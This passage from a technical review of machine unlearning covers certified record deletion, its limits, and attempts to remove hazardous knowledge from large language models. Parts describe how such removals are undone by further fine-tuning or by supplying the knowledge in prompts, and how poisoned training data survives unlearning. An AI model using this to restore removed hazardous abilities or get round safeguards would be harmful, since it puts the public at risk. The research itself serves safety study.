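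Some earlier methods already handle adaptive requests. Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, a method is safe if it is deterministic or uses only randomness drawn after the request arrives. Neel and colleagues' basic algorithm and Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm meet this condition because they add fresh noise at the end. Training a network on data that nobody will ask to delete and fitting a convex model on top also meets it. SISA, the k-means methods of Ginart and colleagues, and Neel and colleagues' version for models with many parameters do not meet it.

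Gupta and colleagues also count Guo and colleagues' Newton update as safe. This looks like a mistake, because the update's only noise is added before training. A requester could divide the possible values of one published weight into 100 equally likely ranges, then ask to delete record 1 if the weight is in the lowest range, record 2 if it is in the next, and so on. The update barely moves the weight, so the weight usually stays in its range. Retraining would draw new noise and could put the weight in any of the 100 ranges.

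### Whether retraining is the right standard

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) argues that even perfect retraining may fail to delete a record. In its example, each record is a number and the model is the sum of the records. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The operator retrains exactly on the remaining records, and the new model is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who knows how people react, but sees only the new model, can tell whether the deleted middle record was −1 or 1.

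In a realistic version, an attack might identify a person as part of the training data. Other members of that person's group then ask for deletion, and the group's absence from the new model reveals which group the person belonged to. Chourasia and Shah prove that an exact method can still reveal a deleted record this way, even if it is safe under a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition. In their construction, an observer who sees only the model published after the tenth request can identify the record with at least 99.2% probability.

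They raise a separate objection to letting algorithms keep secret state. The usual guarantee covers one published model at a time, so an algorithm could satisfy it while keeping a deleted record in its secret state and leaking a little of it with each release. They prove that such algorithms exist for any ε above zero, even when the deletion requests are fixed.

Their alternative definition forbids secret state and requires the new model to be close to the output of some process that never used the deleted record or any request that record influenced. Under adaptive requests, this is possible only if the model also protects the privacy of the remaining records. If each model has a privacy loss of ε₁ for those records and a deletion loss of ε₂ under fixed requests, the total after a requester has seen p models is ε₂ + pε₁. Certified deletion was meant to avoid having to make the whole model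 private, and this definition brings back much of that requirement.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues give the best reply on adaptive requests in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023). They argue that deletion should give people control over how an operator uses their data, which is different from keeping the data secret. After Alice deletes her account, the operator's internal state and later behaviour may depend on her data only through its effects on other people. If Bob copied Alice's post on a public bulletin board, the operator does not have to delete his copy when she deletes her account.

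The test is to replay everyone else's messages to the operator without Alice and check whether the operator could plausibly have ended in the same state. In Chourasia and Shah's example it could, because the same requests from the others produce exactly the same sum without the middle record. The information leaks through other people's decisions to leave, which the operator can hardly refuse.

This reply does not justify secret state, because Cohen and colleagues' definition covers that state too. But how much the state matters depends on the algorithm. Chourasia and Shah prove that some certified algorithms leak without limit, not that all do. In the earlier worked example of Neel and colleagues' algorithm, each update shrinks the trace of a deleted record to about 13% of its previous size, and each released model has fresh noise. If the deletion requests are fixed in advance, someone who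 collects every model released after the deletion learns barely more about the record than they would from the first of those models.

### Certificates for whole networks

Sharding is exact but changes how the operator trains. Since 2024, several groups have tried to certify deletion from a single network.

Binchi Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Newton update. In a non-convex model, the loss may curve downward in some directions, and an ordinary Newton step can then move towards higher loss. As Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, describe the method, it adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

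w⁻ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the remaining records and I is the identity matrix. The operator then adds noise in proportion to a bound on the distance from the retrained model. That bound requires limits on the size of the weights and on how quickly the curvature can change. Guo and Cao found that it becomes very loose when the deleted records are not a random sample, for example because most come from one group of users. In their tests with a small CIFAR-10 network, the loss of accuracy relative to retraining grew as the deletions became more lopsided. Their own method takes several short Newton steps, and limits each to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable.

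Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back to a checkpoint saved K steps before the end of training, take K gradient steps on the remaining data, and add noise. They assume full-batch gradient descent, a bound G on the gradient of any one record, and a bound M on the curvature in either direction. When the operator deletes r of n records after T training steps with step size η, the noise per parameter is

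σ = [2rG/(Mnε)] · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

h(K) = [(1 + ηMn/(n − r))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηM)^K.

Going back further reduces the noise, and going back to the start is the same as retraining. But h grows exponentially with the length of training, since each step can move the two models further apart.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on 94,449 hospital stays with a network of 136,386 parameters. With their estimated constants, and with ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 and 1% of the data deleted, going back 28 steps in a run of 78 requires noise of about 0.035 per parameter. But their run lasted 78 passes through the data in batches of 2,048, or about 3,600 steps. Going back the same fraction of that run requires noise of about 530 per parameter, which would destroy the model. The theorem also does not cover training in batches.

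In their main comparison, they set the noise to 0.01 for every method instead of fixing ε. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For a face classifier with 11 million parameters, going back 37% or less of the way gave a test AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for retraining without noise. At this noise level, the damped Newton step kept an AUC of 0.98 but left a detectable trace of the deleted data. An attack that tried to recognize the deleted people's photographs from the model's outputs scored 0.60, compared with 0.50 against the retrained model.

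Anastasia Koloskova and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all assumptions about the model. Their noisy fine-tuning first shrinks the weights, if necessary, to within a fixed distance of zero, which puts any two starting models within a known distance of each other. It then takes gradient steps of limited length on the remaining data and adds noise at every step. The certificate therefore holds for any network and any loss. Dolgova and Stich (2026) report in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the method cut a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

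Dolgova and Stich show that better tuning cannot fix this. The certificate covers every starting model, including one with random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns a trained network into a good model with a failure rate of 1%. At ε = 1, it must also turn a random network into a good model in the same number of steps, with a failure rate of at most about 2.7%. If that took fewer steps than retraining, it would be a faster way to train from scratch. A method with this kind of certificate therefore cannot guarantee good accuracy and also be much faster than retraining.

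Their own method divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed, so that no single step disturbs the whole network. It also replaces the worst-case distance between starting models with an estimate of the distance between the original model and a retrained one. When they deleted a whole class from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and the deletion took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

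The estimated distance is the weak point, because nobody can bound it for a non-convex model. Dolgova and Stich measure it on ten pairs of training runs with matched random choices. Even if all ten distances fall below some value, they can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of pairs exceed it. The proof is valid if the distance bound holds, but the experiments cannot establish that bound with nearly the certainty implied by the δ of 0.00001 used in their certificates.

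Per-record certificates may reduce the noise needed for deletion, but the proofs do not yet cover deep networks. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) tracks how strongly each record affects the model during training and scales the noise to the record being deleted. The noise required for the same guarantee varied by about a factor of ten between records. The proofs require gradient steps that never move two models further apart, which holds for smooth convex losses with a suitable step size but not for neural networks in general. When training itself is noisy, the proof covers only ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. The experiments delete records only from a model on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. The certificates do not directly cover a sequence of requests, and the amount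 of noise can itself reveal something about the deleted record.

### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

A certificate describes a procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the resulting model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows why with a classifier that stores only the smallest positive example. A dataset with positive examples at 3, 4 and 9 and another with positive examples at 3, 8 and 9 both produce the model "3". Retraining without the example at 3 gives 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. An algorithm that receives only the model and the record to delete cannot determine which answer is right. The paper also proves that no useful algorithm of this kind can guarantee any fixed, finite ε for all datasets when the model is a hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible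 gap between two classes.

An operator can avoid this by storing more information, sometimes much more. With 1,000 records drawn from a million possible values, the simple classifier stores about 10 bits of information about its data. To allow any 100 records to be deleted without access to the rest, it would have to store on the order of 1,000 bits. Making deletion easier may therefore require storing more information about everyone in the training data.

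The same example shows why an auditor cannot confirm deletion by inspecting the model alone. If the person at 9 asks for deletion, the correct model is still "3", the same model an operator would have after ignoring the request. Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued more generally in 2022 that, because different datasets can produce the same weights, deletion is well defined only for the algorithm that produced the weights. To check that an operator honoured a request, an auditor has to examine the code, the records it used and the random numbers it drew.

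## Removing knowledge or hazards from large language models

Every guarantee so far has covered a list of records to delete. People who want to remove something from a large language model often have no such list. They may want to remove all knowledge of how to make pathogens more infectious, or ensure that the model never prints a particular person's address.

### Three aims under one name

"Unlearning" now covers three aims. Record deletion removes the influence of specified training examples, and certified deletion does this with a provable guarantee. Knowledge unlearning tries to remove a fact, topic or ability, regardless of which training examples it came from. Output suppression tries to keep certain text from reaching users, and may leave the model unchanged.

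| Aim | What the operator must specify | Test of success | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record deletion | A list of training examples | Comparison with a model retrained without them | Retraining, sharding, certified deletion |
| Knowledge unlearning | A topic, usually through sample texts | Questions on the topic, ideally also after further training | Extra training that disrupts how the model processes the topic |
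| Output suppression | Kinds of text that users must not receive | Attempts to obtain that text | Refusal training, filters on prompts and answers |

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that suppressing a model's outputs leaves the underlying data in place, and that removing the data may not stop the outputs. The group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers includes Seth Neel but not Sharifi-Malvajerdi. They add that the two aims can conflict. For example, a filter that blocks someone's address has to recognize it, so the operator may need to keep information the person wanted deleted.

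A model can retain a fact even after a record containing it is completely deleted. Suppose a fact appears in 1,000 training documents, and the writer of one asks the operator to delete that document. Even if the operator deletes it exactly, the model can learn the fact about as well from the other 999.

A certificate would require the model to keep the fact. Suppose a model retrained on the 999 documents has a 5% chance of answering a question about the fact incorrectly. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the chance of a wrong answer after certified deletion can be at most 1.105 times 5%, or about 5.5%, so an operator who made the model forget the fact would violate the certificate.

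Bogen and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the licensed images included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model trained without a person's medical record may still infer that person's illness from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt.

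### Hazards without a list

Deleting all 1,000 documents would remove the fact only if the operator found every copy, paraphrase and translation, and if nothing else in the data implied it. For a hazardous ability, it is unclear what to look for. Bogen and colleagues accept that some material is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and that an operator may be able to find and remove it. But a model can also work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and few people would want that chemistry removed.

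In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge may come from a few identifiable documents, but a capability comes from combining many pieces, most of them harmless, and no particular set of records is responsible for it. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because a deletion request names specific data.

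Users can also put the missing knowledge back. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with a model whose concepts are built from six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the operator deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to remain for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it.

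The user looks for a prompt that makes M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x), where M is the original model, M′ is the model after deletion and x is a question about the forbidden topic. Better deletion cannot prevent this, because this approach works even on a model that never trained on the topic. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model. They apply the argument only to controlling content, not to privacy requests.

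This matters less the more the user has to supply, since someone who must paste in a complete laboratory protocol already has it. Bogen and colleagues reply that a model could still explain steps the person does not understand, or supply one missing detail that is harmless on its own.

### How knowledge unlearning works, and what comes back

Since 2024, much of the work on hazardous knowledge has used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers the model's score on WMDP but not on general tests.

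A serious flaw in the benchmark is that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who reported this in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore used 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a separate test that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

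The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by adjusting the parameters to make a text less probable. This tends to damage unrelated knowledge, so developers usually add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, towards random noise when the text is hazardous. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules that turn the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, while keeping the activations for harmless text the same.

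None of these methods is designed to reproduce the model that retraining would have produced, and none comes with an ε guarantee. They may also hide knowledge without removing it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that much of the effect of representation misdirection comes from noise that the altered model injects when it detects a hazardous topic.

Further training can directly test whether knowledge has been removed from a model. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after training consistently failed within at most several hundred steps of further training. In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles could not have taught the model the biology in the test questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

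Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, found similar weaknesses in image classifiers. They deleted the training images of one class, then tested whether small changes to the weights could bring the class back. After deletion by gradient ascent or by influence functions, which estimate each record's effect on the model, recovery differed markedly from that of a retrained model. When the model was simply trained further on the remaining data, recovery was close to that of the retrained model.

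A certificate would protect against this kind of recovery. If two models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, they remain so after anyone applies the same further training to both. When ε and δ are small, an attacker is therefore hardly more likely to restore an ability in the certified model than in the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues use this similarity to the retrained model to prove what they describe as the first limits on how much a model can regain after certified deletion, if its weights move only a bounded distance. But a certificate gives little protection if the retrained model could easily regain the ability too, and nobody has a practical certificate for a network the size of a modern language model.

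### Poisoned data and a complete list

A vague target may not be the only reason knowledge unlearning fails, because methods without certificates also have trouble deleting records from neural networks, where the target is precise. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that the only known way to delete records exactly from a non-convex model is to retrain all or part of it. Faster methods usually have an unknown ε, which researchers estimate by attacking the models.

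If an attack distinguishes models after deletion from retrained models with a 20% error rate in each direction, then ε must be at least ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, ignoring δ. A failed attack proves very little, because a better one might succeed. Triantafillou and colleagues used estimates of this kind to score a 2023 competition in which 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of people's photographs from a model that predicts age. The best entries beat earlier methods, but their scores were estimates and did not certify deletion.

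*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stronger test. Its three senior authors all helped found the theory of certified deletion. Neel co-wrote "Descent-to-Delete", and Ayush Sekhari and Gautam Kamath co-wrote "Remember What You Want to Forget". Sharifi-Malvajerdi was not involved in the 2024 paper.

Data poisoning means tampering with training examples to change how a model behaves. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters. They then tested eight unlearning methods, using the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. A successful method should produce a model that behaves like one retrained without those records.

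One of their attacks adds a random noise pattern ξ to each poisoned example, and the researchers keep a copy of every pattern. After deletion, they measure how closely the model's gradient g on the clean example lines up with the pattern:

I = (g · ξ)/(s‖g‖),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains nothing of the patterns, these scores average zero. A clearly positive average shows that traces remain. On the image classifier, a standard attack gave most of the methods a good result, but the noise patterns revealed traces after every one of them.

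Other attacks damage the model's behaviour. In one, 1,250 poisoned images cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. Gradient descent on the remaining images raised accuracy to 86.7%. Three other methods, including gradient descent with added noise, reduced it to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But plain gradient descent typically failed against targeted poisons, which make a model misclassify particular images chosen by the attacker.

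Gradient descent followed by noise fails here, although it is also the basis of Neel and colleagues' certified algorithm. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records move the model a long way, and in directions that the clean data hardly affect. Tests on simple linear models supported both explanations. Such a displacement could not persist under the strongly convex losses that "Descent-to-Delete" assumes, because gradient descent on the remaining records pulls the model back wherever the deleted ones had pushed it. But a neural network's loss can be nearly flat in some directions, and training on the remaining records then leaves the displacement in place.

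These models were small, and poisoned records are designed to have unusually large effects. Ordinary records may be easier to delete. But the methods had a complete and correct list of the records to delete, which an operator trying to remove a hazardous ability would not have.

### Filtering the data before training

Leaving material out of the training data is the closest practical equivalent to the retraining standard. A model that was never trained on the excluded documents meets the standard exactly for those documents, but this approach requires a full training run, and the guarantee covers only the documents that the filter caught.

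O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the keywords, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a trained classifier in the final stage to put back harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, and they found no loss on general tests.

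The strong filter would remove about 8.4 million documents from a set of 100 million. In the earlier worked example, Sekhari and colleagues' method guaranteed only about 120 deletions from a million records.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics.

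The filter did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues' argument implies. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this and gave the best overall protection. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

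The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly better than the longest-answer rule. These experiments don't rule out that a stronger model could work out more of the missing biology from what remains.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse.

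Hacking ability may be hard to remove, because writing an attack draws on ordinary programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by only about a sixth.

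This is weaker evidence about filtering than it may seem. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as the previous one and differs mainly in later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, the model would keep anything its base had already learned about hacking. The high score could also come from general improvements in coding. Barez and colleagues had warned that a model might reconstruct security exploits from basic programming concepts. Moonshot's figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

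### Is a safeguard without a certificate worth having?

Bogen and colleagues do not expect technical unlearning methods to improve much soon. They warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalize that makes a model useful also lets it work around small, targeted removals. Barez and colleagues add that removal can have harmful side effects. For example, a model stripped of its knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in the code it writes.

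Supporters of unlearning reply that reducing a hazard is useful even without proof that it is gone. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Bogen and colleagues quote, said that unlearning can help remove abilities that would aid people in making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering and circuit breaking as "useful – but not unbreakable".

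The two sides overlap. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal co-wrote both "Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" and "Deep Ignorance". Bogen and colleagues accept that reasonable but imperfect efforts may satisfy some laws. They mainly object to presenting unlearning as a general solution.

An imperfect safeguard is easiest to justify when the developer keeps control of the model. A company that runs its own model can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, correct mistakes and stop users from training the model further. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and remove any filters around it, so the only safeguards left are those in the weights.

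O'Brien and colleagues argue that when weights are published, an attacker's main obstacle is data. They concede that 10,000 training steps is not much and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. But the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous training material might be even harder to assemble. They estimate that collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. That might deter an individual, but only one group has to do it, because that group can then publish the altered model for everyone else.
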